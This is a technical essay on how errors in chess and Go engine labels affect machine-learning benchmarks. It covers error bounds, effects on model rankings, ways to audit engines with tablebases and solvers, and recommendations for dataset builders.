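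A model trained on engine labels could become more accurate than the labels by averaging out errors that don't follow a pattern, much as a model trained on human games can play better than the people in its data. Ruoss and colleagues think their kind of supervised training is unlikely to produce a model much stronger than the engine that labelled the data. Even if they're right, a model could still improve on the labels, because the engine produced them with short searches. Stockfish 16 played more than 200 Elo points better when it could divide 1.5 seconds freely among the moves than when it used the labelling method. A best-move test with ChessBench labels would mark the stronger setting wrong wherever it had found a better move.

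### Are engine errors too rare to matter?

One could object that a modern engine is wrong so seldom that none of this matters. Ruoss and colleagues offer some support for this. In their labelling setup, Stockfish 16 solved 99.8% of 10,000 puzzles, and given 1.5 seconds per position it solved 100.0%. So the short searches failed on only about 20 puzzles. (Puzzles have clear tactical solutions, so they say little about fortresses or other positions that are hard for different reasons.)

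The objection is largely correct for overall accuracy. Since c can't be negative or larger than e, measured accuracy can't differ from true accuracy by more than e. Label errors can therefore reverse the ranking of two models only if their true accuracies differ by less than 2e. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a lead of more than two percentage points is safe even when one model copies every engine error and the other copies none.

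The objection is weaker when researchers study the positions on which the model and the engine disagree. These are often the interesting ones, because they contain the model's apparent mistakes and any moves the engine missed. With two labels and independent errors, the engine is wrong and the model right on a share ea of positions, and the reverse is true on a share (1 − e)(1 − a). The engine's share of the blame is therefore

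$$\frac{ea}{ea + (1-e)(1-a)}$$

For an engine that is right 99% of the time, this gives:

| Model's true accuracy | Positions with disagreement | Disagreements in which the engine is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30.4% | 2% |
| 85% | 15.7% | 5% |
| 95% | 5.9% | 16% |
| 99% | 2.0% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 1.1% | 91% |

The engine's error rate is 1% in every row. When the model is weak, its errors cause almost every disagreement, so the researcher can safely trust the engine. As the model improves and its errors become rarer, the engine's errors account for a larger share of the disagreements. Once the two are equally accurate, the engine is no more likely than the model to be right when they disagree.

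When a model copies the engine's errors, these percentages fall, but the labels are no more accurate. If the 95% accurate model copies half of the engine's errors, the engine is wrong in only 10% of its disagreements with the model. The copied errors now appear as agreements, so a review of the disagreements won't find them.

The 99% figure is an assumption. Measured error rates in solved positions range from almost zero to several per cent or more, depending on the engine, its search budget and the type of position.

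### Selecting hard positions

Easy positions don't distinguish between strong models, so researchers often remove them. A common method is to keep only the positions that existing models get wrong, but a model is counted as wrong when it disagrees with the label.

Suppose an engine labels 10,000 positions and gets 100 wrong. A researcher then keeps only the positions where a 95% accurate model disagrees with the engine. About 590 positions remain, 95 of them with wrong labels, so the share of wrong labels rises from 1% to 16%.

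The more models that must fail on a position, the more likely it is that the position's label is wrong. If a second model of the same accuracy must also fail, and the two models' errors are independent, about 115 positions remain, and the label is wrong in 90 of them, or 78%. In practice, a position that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other too, so more of the real failures would remain and the share of wrong labels would be lower.

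*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found this effect in image recognition, where selecting images that models fail on increases the share of wrong labels. It adds that strong models may be affected most, because more of their apparent errors can fall on images without a correct label.

Selecting positions by engine score can concentrate errors even when no model is used. A gap of at least 75 centipawns between the best and second-best moves may appear only because the engine overrated the best move or underrated the second-best. Press and Golubev reduced this risk by evaluating the test positions again at depth 18 and requiring the positive positions to stay at least 75 centipawns above the negative ones. This would catch errors that a deeper search corrects, but not those that persist at both depths.

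The larger training set was built differently, which made its labels less sensitive to small errors. "Winning" positions scored between +125 and +250 centipawns and "losing" ones between −250 and −125, with nothing in between. An evaluation would have to be off by at least 250 centipawns to put a position in the opposite group. Some "winning" positions may still be draws, because the label means only that the score fell within that range.

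For its symmetry tests, *Beyond Accuracy* kept only pairs of positions that Stockfish scored consistently. This filter removes some positions that Stockfish misjudged and some that are simply difficult. A model may therefore be more accurate on the remaining positions than on an unfiltered set.

### Can label errors change which model comes first?

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) identified wrong labels in widely used test sets and showed that correcting them could change which model scored highest.

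Newer studies suggest that corrections usually change scores more than rankings. *Hard or Mislabeled?* accepted a second answer for an image when both of the study's judges named it. This raised the best model's accuracy by 10.5 percentage points on a sample of 598 images, though some increase was likely because an extra accepted answer can't lower a score. The rankings on ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of difficult images, changed much less. Kendall's tau between the rankings before and after correction was 0.90, where 1 means identical. If there were no ties, about one pair of models in twenty changed places.

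A broader conclusion about the models was less stable. The researchers calculated effective robustness, which measures how much better or worse models do on a harder test than their ordinary accuracy would predict. For 22 models that match images with text, correcting the labels raised it from −3.7 to +2.1 points, or from worse than expected to better. On the half of the benchmark that had human corrections, it stayed negative, rising from −12.5 to −8.4. The change of sign therefore depends partly on corrections by the judges, who had missed about a third of the wrong labels that a human annotator found.

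*First-Order In-Context Shapley* compared models trained on four versions of HH-RLHF. Correcting the test labels raised all four scores by less than one percentage point and did not change their ranking. *BenchMarker* (2026) studied a different defect, badly written multiple-choice questions. Removing them moved some of the ten language models by up to two places in the ranking, more than removing the same number of questions at random did.

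Simulations with random errors can make results look more reliable than they are. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), which tests language models' safety in different countries, uses an automated judge. The paper simulated errors by flipping labels at random 1,000 times, at rates based on how often the judge had disagreed with other assessments. The rankings barely changed, as the formula for independent errors predicts. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't rule out systematic bias. An engine's misjudgement of a whole class of positions would be a bias of that kind.

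*Beyond Accuracy* ranks language models by the average difference between their chess evaluations and Stockfish's at depth 10. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with 330 centipawns and GPT-5.1 second with 362. If Stockfish's scores differ from those of a better reference by d centipawns on average, replacing Stockfish with that reference would change each model's result by at most d. The top two models could therefore change places if d is more than about 16, but only if nearly all of Stockfish's errors favoured Claude. DeepSeek Chat in fourth place and Gemini 2.5 Flash in fifth are 153 centipawns apart, so d would have to be more than 76 to reverse their order.

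## How can an engine be audited when nobody can check its answers?

People who can't judge a position themselves can often follow a demonstration of who is winning. In one position from *Beyond Accuracy*, Stockfish found a mate in eight for Black only when it searched deeper. Few people could find that mate. But once Black's king has moved out of check, anyone who knows the rules can confirm that every further check loses White's queen or rook, and that Black threatens mate on two squares.

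A weak program can also confirm a strong program's mistakes. Lan and colleagues tested this in NoGo, a relative of Go in which capturing is illegal. They checked a neural network's play with a conventional search program that had lost all 1,000 of its games to the network. They added one or two stones to positions from 20 of the network's self-play games, and for half of those games they found mistakes that the search program could confirm.

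Some demonstrations are too long or too subtle to follow. In the Go experiments, amateurs could not confirm some of the mistakes that programs made when using search, even though the researchers showed them the better move next to the worse one.

### Playing out a disagreement

Suppose engine A evaluates a position as a win for White and engine B evaluates it as a draw. An auditor who can't tell which is right can let A choose White's moves and B choose Black's. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* suggests this method for comparing two editions of an opening book. Each engine plays the side it rates higher than the other engine does, because it may have found good moves for that side that the other missed.

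The auditor records both evaluations after every move. If B's evaluation jumps from a draw to a win for White, the moves just before the jump probably contain the tactic that B missed. Play continues until checkmate, a capture too large to recover from, or a position in the tablebases. The cyclic attacks on KataGo ended with such a capture, which any player could see.

White's win in one line doesn't prove that White was winning at the start, because Black may have made a mistake later. KataGo's *7x7 Highlights and Discoveries* (2021) gives an example from Go on a 7×7 board. A team that analysed the game in 2011 rejected Black's fifth move because Black lost in the line they published. According to KataGo's analysis, Black could still have won that line by playing differently at move 11 or move 23.

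Errors can also cancel out. *Tablebase revelations* (2026) uses the new eight-piece tables to check a rook ending from 1980 in which White was two pawns up. The position was a draw until Black's 43rd move, which lost, but White missed the only winning reply, which made the position a draw again. An auditor who looked only at the outcome would have missed both mistakes.

The auditor has to work backward through the losing side's moves and try the alternatives to each. A complete proof needs only one good move for the winner at each turn, but it must cover every legal move by the loser. If the loser has 30 legal moves at each of five turns, that makes 24.3 million lines.

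Most of an opponent's possible moves usually lose quickly, so a proof can sometimes be short enough to read. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (Mhalla and Prost, 2013) proves that chess on a particular 5×5 board is a draw. The game has about 9 × 10¹⁸ legal positions. One part of the proof gives White an answer to every reasonable move by Black, so that White never loses, and the other part does the same for Black. An adapted version of Stockfish found forced mates against the unreasonable moves. Mhalla and Prost say a person can check the whole proof. They also found drawn positions that the adapted Stockfish scored as high as +6.

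Playing out a position can't reveal a good move that both players overlook. For decades, analysts believed that Black wins by 9 points on the 7×7 board under Japanese rules. In 2020, analysis with KataGo found a probing cut for White that reduces the margin to 8. Players who didn't know about the cut could have played the opening out many times and got 9 every time. KataGo's site still calls 8 the probable value, because KataGo may be missing something too.

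A refutation may also need checking. ChessBase's *Cooks and finds with 8-piece tablebases* describes a composed chess puzzle that an earlier analyst claimed to have refuted. The eight-piece tablebases showed that the refutation was wrong.

### Solving a single position

For some positions, a program can calculate the exact value without solving a whole class of endings. FinalGen, which Pedro Pérez Romero released in 2012, does this for chess positions in which each side has at most one piece besides its king and pawns. Pawns can't move backwards, so a given position can lead to only some of the positions possible with the same material, and FinalGen builds a table of just those.

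Müller and Haworth (2019), in *FinalGen revisited*, used it on a queen ending between Vidit Gujrathi and Erwin l'Ami from the 2018 Chess Olympiad. FinalGen found a win for White in 33 moves. Vidit pushed his f-pawn instead, which turned the win into a draw. Stockfish was analysing the game live and missed this completely, although Müller and Haworth don't give its version or search budget. On a 2018 laptop, the calculation took 2 hours and 22 minutes and needed 160 gigabytes of disk space. (White's g-pawn faces Black's, so this position is now also in the partial eight-piece tablebase, where the answer takes a single lookup.)

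Another of their cases shows that playing out a position can give the wrong answer. In the first TCEC Cup, a 2018 tournament for chess engines, Leela had White against Ethereal in a game that came down to nine pieces in total. FinalGen proved that White was winning, but the win could take up to 159 half-moves to become clear. Leela had lost the winning position by move 120, and the game ended as a draw under the organisers' rules at move 175. If an auditor had tested the label "White wins" by playing this game out from move 94, the draw would have counted against the label even though it was correct.

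The calculation for that position took nearly six hours and 323 gigabytes. For the position twenty moves earlier in the same game, FinalGen would have needed 11 terabytes. FinalGen also sometimes returns only "win or draw", as the current version does for two of the eleven examples Romero published with it.

Human experts can be wrong about these positions too. Müller had often claimed that Black could hold a certain ending with a bishop against a rook because it was a fortress. In 2012, Jonathan Hawkins pointed out that White can win, partly through a surprising exchange of pawns, and FinalGen confirms the win. If neither player knew about the exchange, playing the ending out would probably have supported Müller's claim.

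Go programs can solve some local problems exactly, such as whether a group of stones can survive. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a solver that must find a reply to every move by the attacker. It stops only when some of the group's stones are safe even if the attacker could play any number of moves in a row. To save time, the solver identifies the part of the board on which its proof depends. Stones elsewhere can't affect the result, so one proof covers all the attacker's moves outside that area.

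The solver's neural network made serious mistakes, which the search corrected. In one problem, after White made a move that saves White's group, the network gave Black a value of 0.99, where 1 is a certain win. The search eventually lowered that value to −0.95 and proved that White lives. In another problem, the solver found a second correct first move that was missing from the answer key, a well-known book.

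Given five minutes per problem, the solver could solve 83 of 106 problems. It determines only whether the group lives. In one case, it chose a move that saves the group but leaves it with less territory than the book's move does, so its choice would be a poor label for the best move on the whole board. According to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, a blog post about KataGo, problem 120 of the classical collection *Igo Hatsuyoron* is still considered unsolved despite many person-years of study.

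### What a clean sample proves

Checking a random sample can put an upper limit on an engine's error rate. Suppose an auditor picks 3,000 random positions that the tablebases cover, runs the engine on them without access to the tablebases, and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the probability of finding no errors in n positions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

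$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a sample of 3,000 positions contains no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 0.1%, because a higher true rate would produce an error-free sample less than 5% of the time. One error would raise the bound to about 0.16%, and three would raise it to about 0.26%.

The calculation assumes that the positions are independent. Positions from the same game often aren't, because an engine that misjudges a position is likely to misjudge the next one too. In the worst case, all the labels from one game are right or wrong together. Then 3,000 positions from 100 games provide no more information than 100 independent positions would, and the bound is about 3%.

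A low overall error rate can also hide a high rate in a rare type of position. If 1% of the positions are fortresses, the sample contains about 30 of them. Finding no errors in those 30 gives an upper bound of about 9.5% on the engine's error rate for fortresses. To get a tighter bound, the auditor has to sample fortresses separately.

The harder problem is that most positions in a dataset have no known value. Let s be the share of positions that the tablebases cover, and let e_s and e_u be the engine's error rates on solved and unsolved positions. The overall error rate is

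$$e = s\,e_s + (1-s)\,e_u$$

The audit bounds only e_s, the engine's error rate on solved positions. If 5% of positions are solved, and the engine errs on 0.1% of those and 2% of the rest, its overall error rate is about 1.9%.

To say anything about the unsolved positions, the auditor has to assume that e_u is at most some multiple k of e_s. The auditor must also use the same engine version, network and search budget for the solved and unsolved positions. The right value of k isn't obvious. With the same network and 100 visits, KataGo made mistakes about a hundred times as often on one of Husna and Müller's sets of Go endgames as on another. If k is 100, the bound of 0.1% on e_s becomes a bound of 10% on e_u, which is too high to be of much use.

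An auditor could test this assumption with the partial eight-piece tablebase by choosing k from endings with up to seven pieces, then checking whether the resulting bound holds with eight. A failure would show that k was too low, while a success would be encouraging but only weak evidence about middlegames with 25 pieces.

An auditor can also sample positions from the whole dataset and try to settle each one, by solving it if possible. The auditor must then count the positions that remain unsettled. Suppose 2,900 of 3,000 sampled positions have correct labels and the other 100 cannot be settled. If the auditor leaves those 100 out, the upper bound on the error rate still appears to be about 0.1%. But they are probably the hardest positions in the sample, and if all their labels were wrong, the sample's error rate would be 3.3%.

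### Estimating the errors that nobody found

An auditor can look for errors with two methods and use the overlap between the results to estimate how many errors both missed. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping.

Suppose a longer search exposes 40 errors in a dataset, and a consistency check exposes 30, of which 12 are the same. The consistency check found 12 of the 40 errors that the longer search found, or 30%. If it also finds 30% of all errors, its 30 errors imply a total of 100:

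$$N \approx \frac{40 \times 30}{12} = 100$$

The two methods found 58 different errors between them, so about 42 of an estimated 100 remain undiscovered. The estimate is rough because both methods found only 12 of the same errors, and the 95% range for the total is about 65 to 130.

The estimate depends on the two methods finding errors independently. But some errors are easier to find than others, and both methods tend to find the easy ones. Suppose a dataset has 50 easy errors and 200 hard ones. The longer search finds 30 of the easy errors and the consistency check finds 20, with 12 in common. Each method also finds 10 of the hard errors, with none in common. The totals are again 40, 30 and 12, so the estimate is still 100, but the dataset has 250 errors.

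The estimate can also be too high. If one method mostly finds missed tactics and the other mostly finds misjudged fortresses, few errors will be found by both, even if each method finds nearly all the errors of its kind. False alarms also inflate the estimate, because the two methods are unlikely to raise the same ones. If 10 of the longer search's 40 reported errors were actually correct labels, and the other method flagged none of them, the estimate would fall to 75. The auditor therefore has to confirm each error before counting it.

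Errors that neither a longer search nor a rotation of the board can detect don't affect any of these numbers. A dataset could contain a thousand mislabelled cyclic groups that both methods miss, and the estimate would still be 100.

### What a dataset builder can do

Dataset builders can start by searching doubtful positions again with more computation. Good candidates are positions close to a threshold and those whose evaluation changes with search depth or when the board is reflected. In ChessBench, searching just 2% of the moves again for one second each would add about 3,500 days of computation to the original 8,864.

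This method misses stable errors, such as fortresses that get the same wrong score at every depth. When the two searches disagree, the longer one can be wrong, as it was in some of the Go endgames, so it is safer to mark the label as disputed than to replace it automatically. Repeating the search on a random sample of apparently stable positions would also show how often their labels change.

The builder can instead withhold labels near the threshold. Suppose 10% of 100,000 positions are close and have an error rate of 8%, while the rest have an error rate of 0.2%. Withholding the close positions lowers the overall rate from 0.98% to 0.2%. But it also makes the test easier, which can change the order of the models:

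| Model | Accuracy on clear positions | Accuracy on close positions | Accuracy on all positions | Accuracy after withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 97% | 70% | 94.3% | 97% |
| Y | 96% | 85% | 94.9% | 96% |

Y is more accurate overall, but X ranks first once the close positions are removed. Lan and colleagues similarly excluded positions for which the examiner's network and its search differed by more than 10 percentage points. This made their reference answers more reliable but also removed positions that were difficult for the network.

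The builder can reduce this bias by settling a random sample of the withheld positions with a solver or a much longer search. The builder can then combine a model's accuracy on that sample with its accuracy on the positions that were not withheld, weighting each by its group's share of all positions. At a minimum, the builder should report how many positions were withheld and why.

Recording how the engine produced each label takes far fewer resources. A useful record includes the engine's version and network, the search budget, the rules, any tablebases used, and the original score as well as the final label. Most of this information is the same for every label, so the dataset needs to store it only once. Adding an eight-byte score to each of the 15.3 billion move labels in ChessBench would take about 122 gigabytes. Even a full record doesn't guarantee that someone else will get the same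 answer, since KataGo's results varied between runs with the same settings.

It also helps to record whether a label is an estimate or a proven value. Takizawa's program for solving Othello distinguished between the two, so it could identify which positions still needed an exact search. In a dataset, recording the distinction would prevent someone from later replacing a proven value with a newer engine's estimate.

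With these records, the builder can correct labels as better engines and tablebases appear. Lichess offers its partial eight-piece tablebase through a public interface or as a 63-tebibyte download. The tablebase ignores the fifty-move rule, so the builder has to check separately whether a win is possible under tournament rules.

When no exact answers exist, better labels may require a better engine. After an attempt at a 9×9 Go opening book produced poor evaluations, KataGo's developer trained a network specifically for that board size. According to KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net*, the training games took several months on three powerful GPUs. Some games started from positions in the failed book, and others from blind spots people had identified.

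Changing the labels makes old results harder to compare with new ones. KataGo's website keeps earlier, dated editions of its opening books alongside the current ones, and a benchmark can do the same. Researchers then have to run the older models on the new edition or report results on both. They should also avoid checking only the labels that a favoured model disagrees with, because any corrections would tend to raise that model's score.

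The table matches common errors with methods that can find them and methods that may miss them.

| Type of error | Methods that can find it | Methods that may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Tactic just beyond the search | longer search; playing out the winning line | a second engine that also neglects the key move |
| Fortress scored as a win | tablebase; a proof that a person can read; a flat score across depths, as a warning only | longer search; rotating or reflecting the board |
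| Misjudged cyclic group in Go | adversarial training; playing against someone who knows the attack; comparing complete and broken rings | other Go engines; rotating the board; sometimes longer search |
| One-point mistake in a Go endgame | exact solver, if the regions are separate | adversarial training; longer search |
| Evaluation that changes when the board is reflected | consistency check; often longer search | matches between engines |
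| Good move marked wrong because the key accepts only one | tablebase or solver that lists every correct move | any check of the position's value alone |
| Error that all available engines share | exact solution; sometimes adversarial training or a human expert | disagreement between those engines; playing out with them |
| Wrong rule, such as ignoring the fifty-move limit | comparing the recorded settings with the intended rules | longer search with the same settings |
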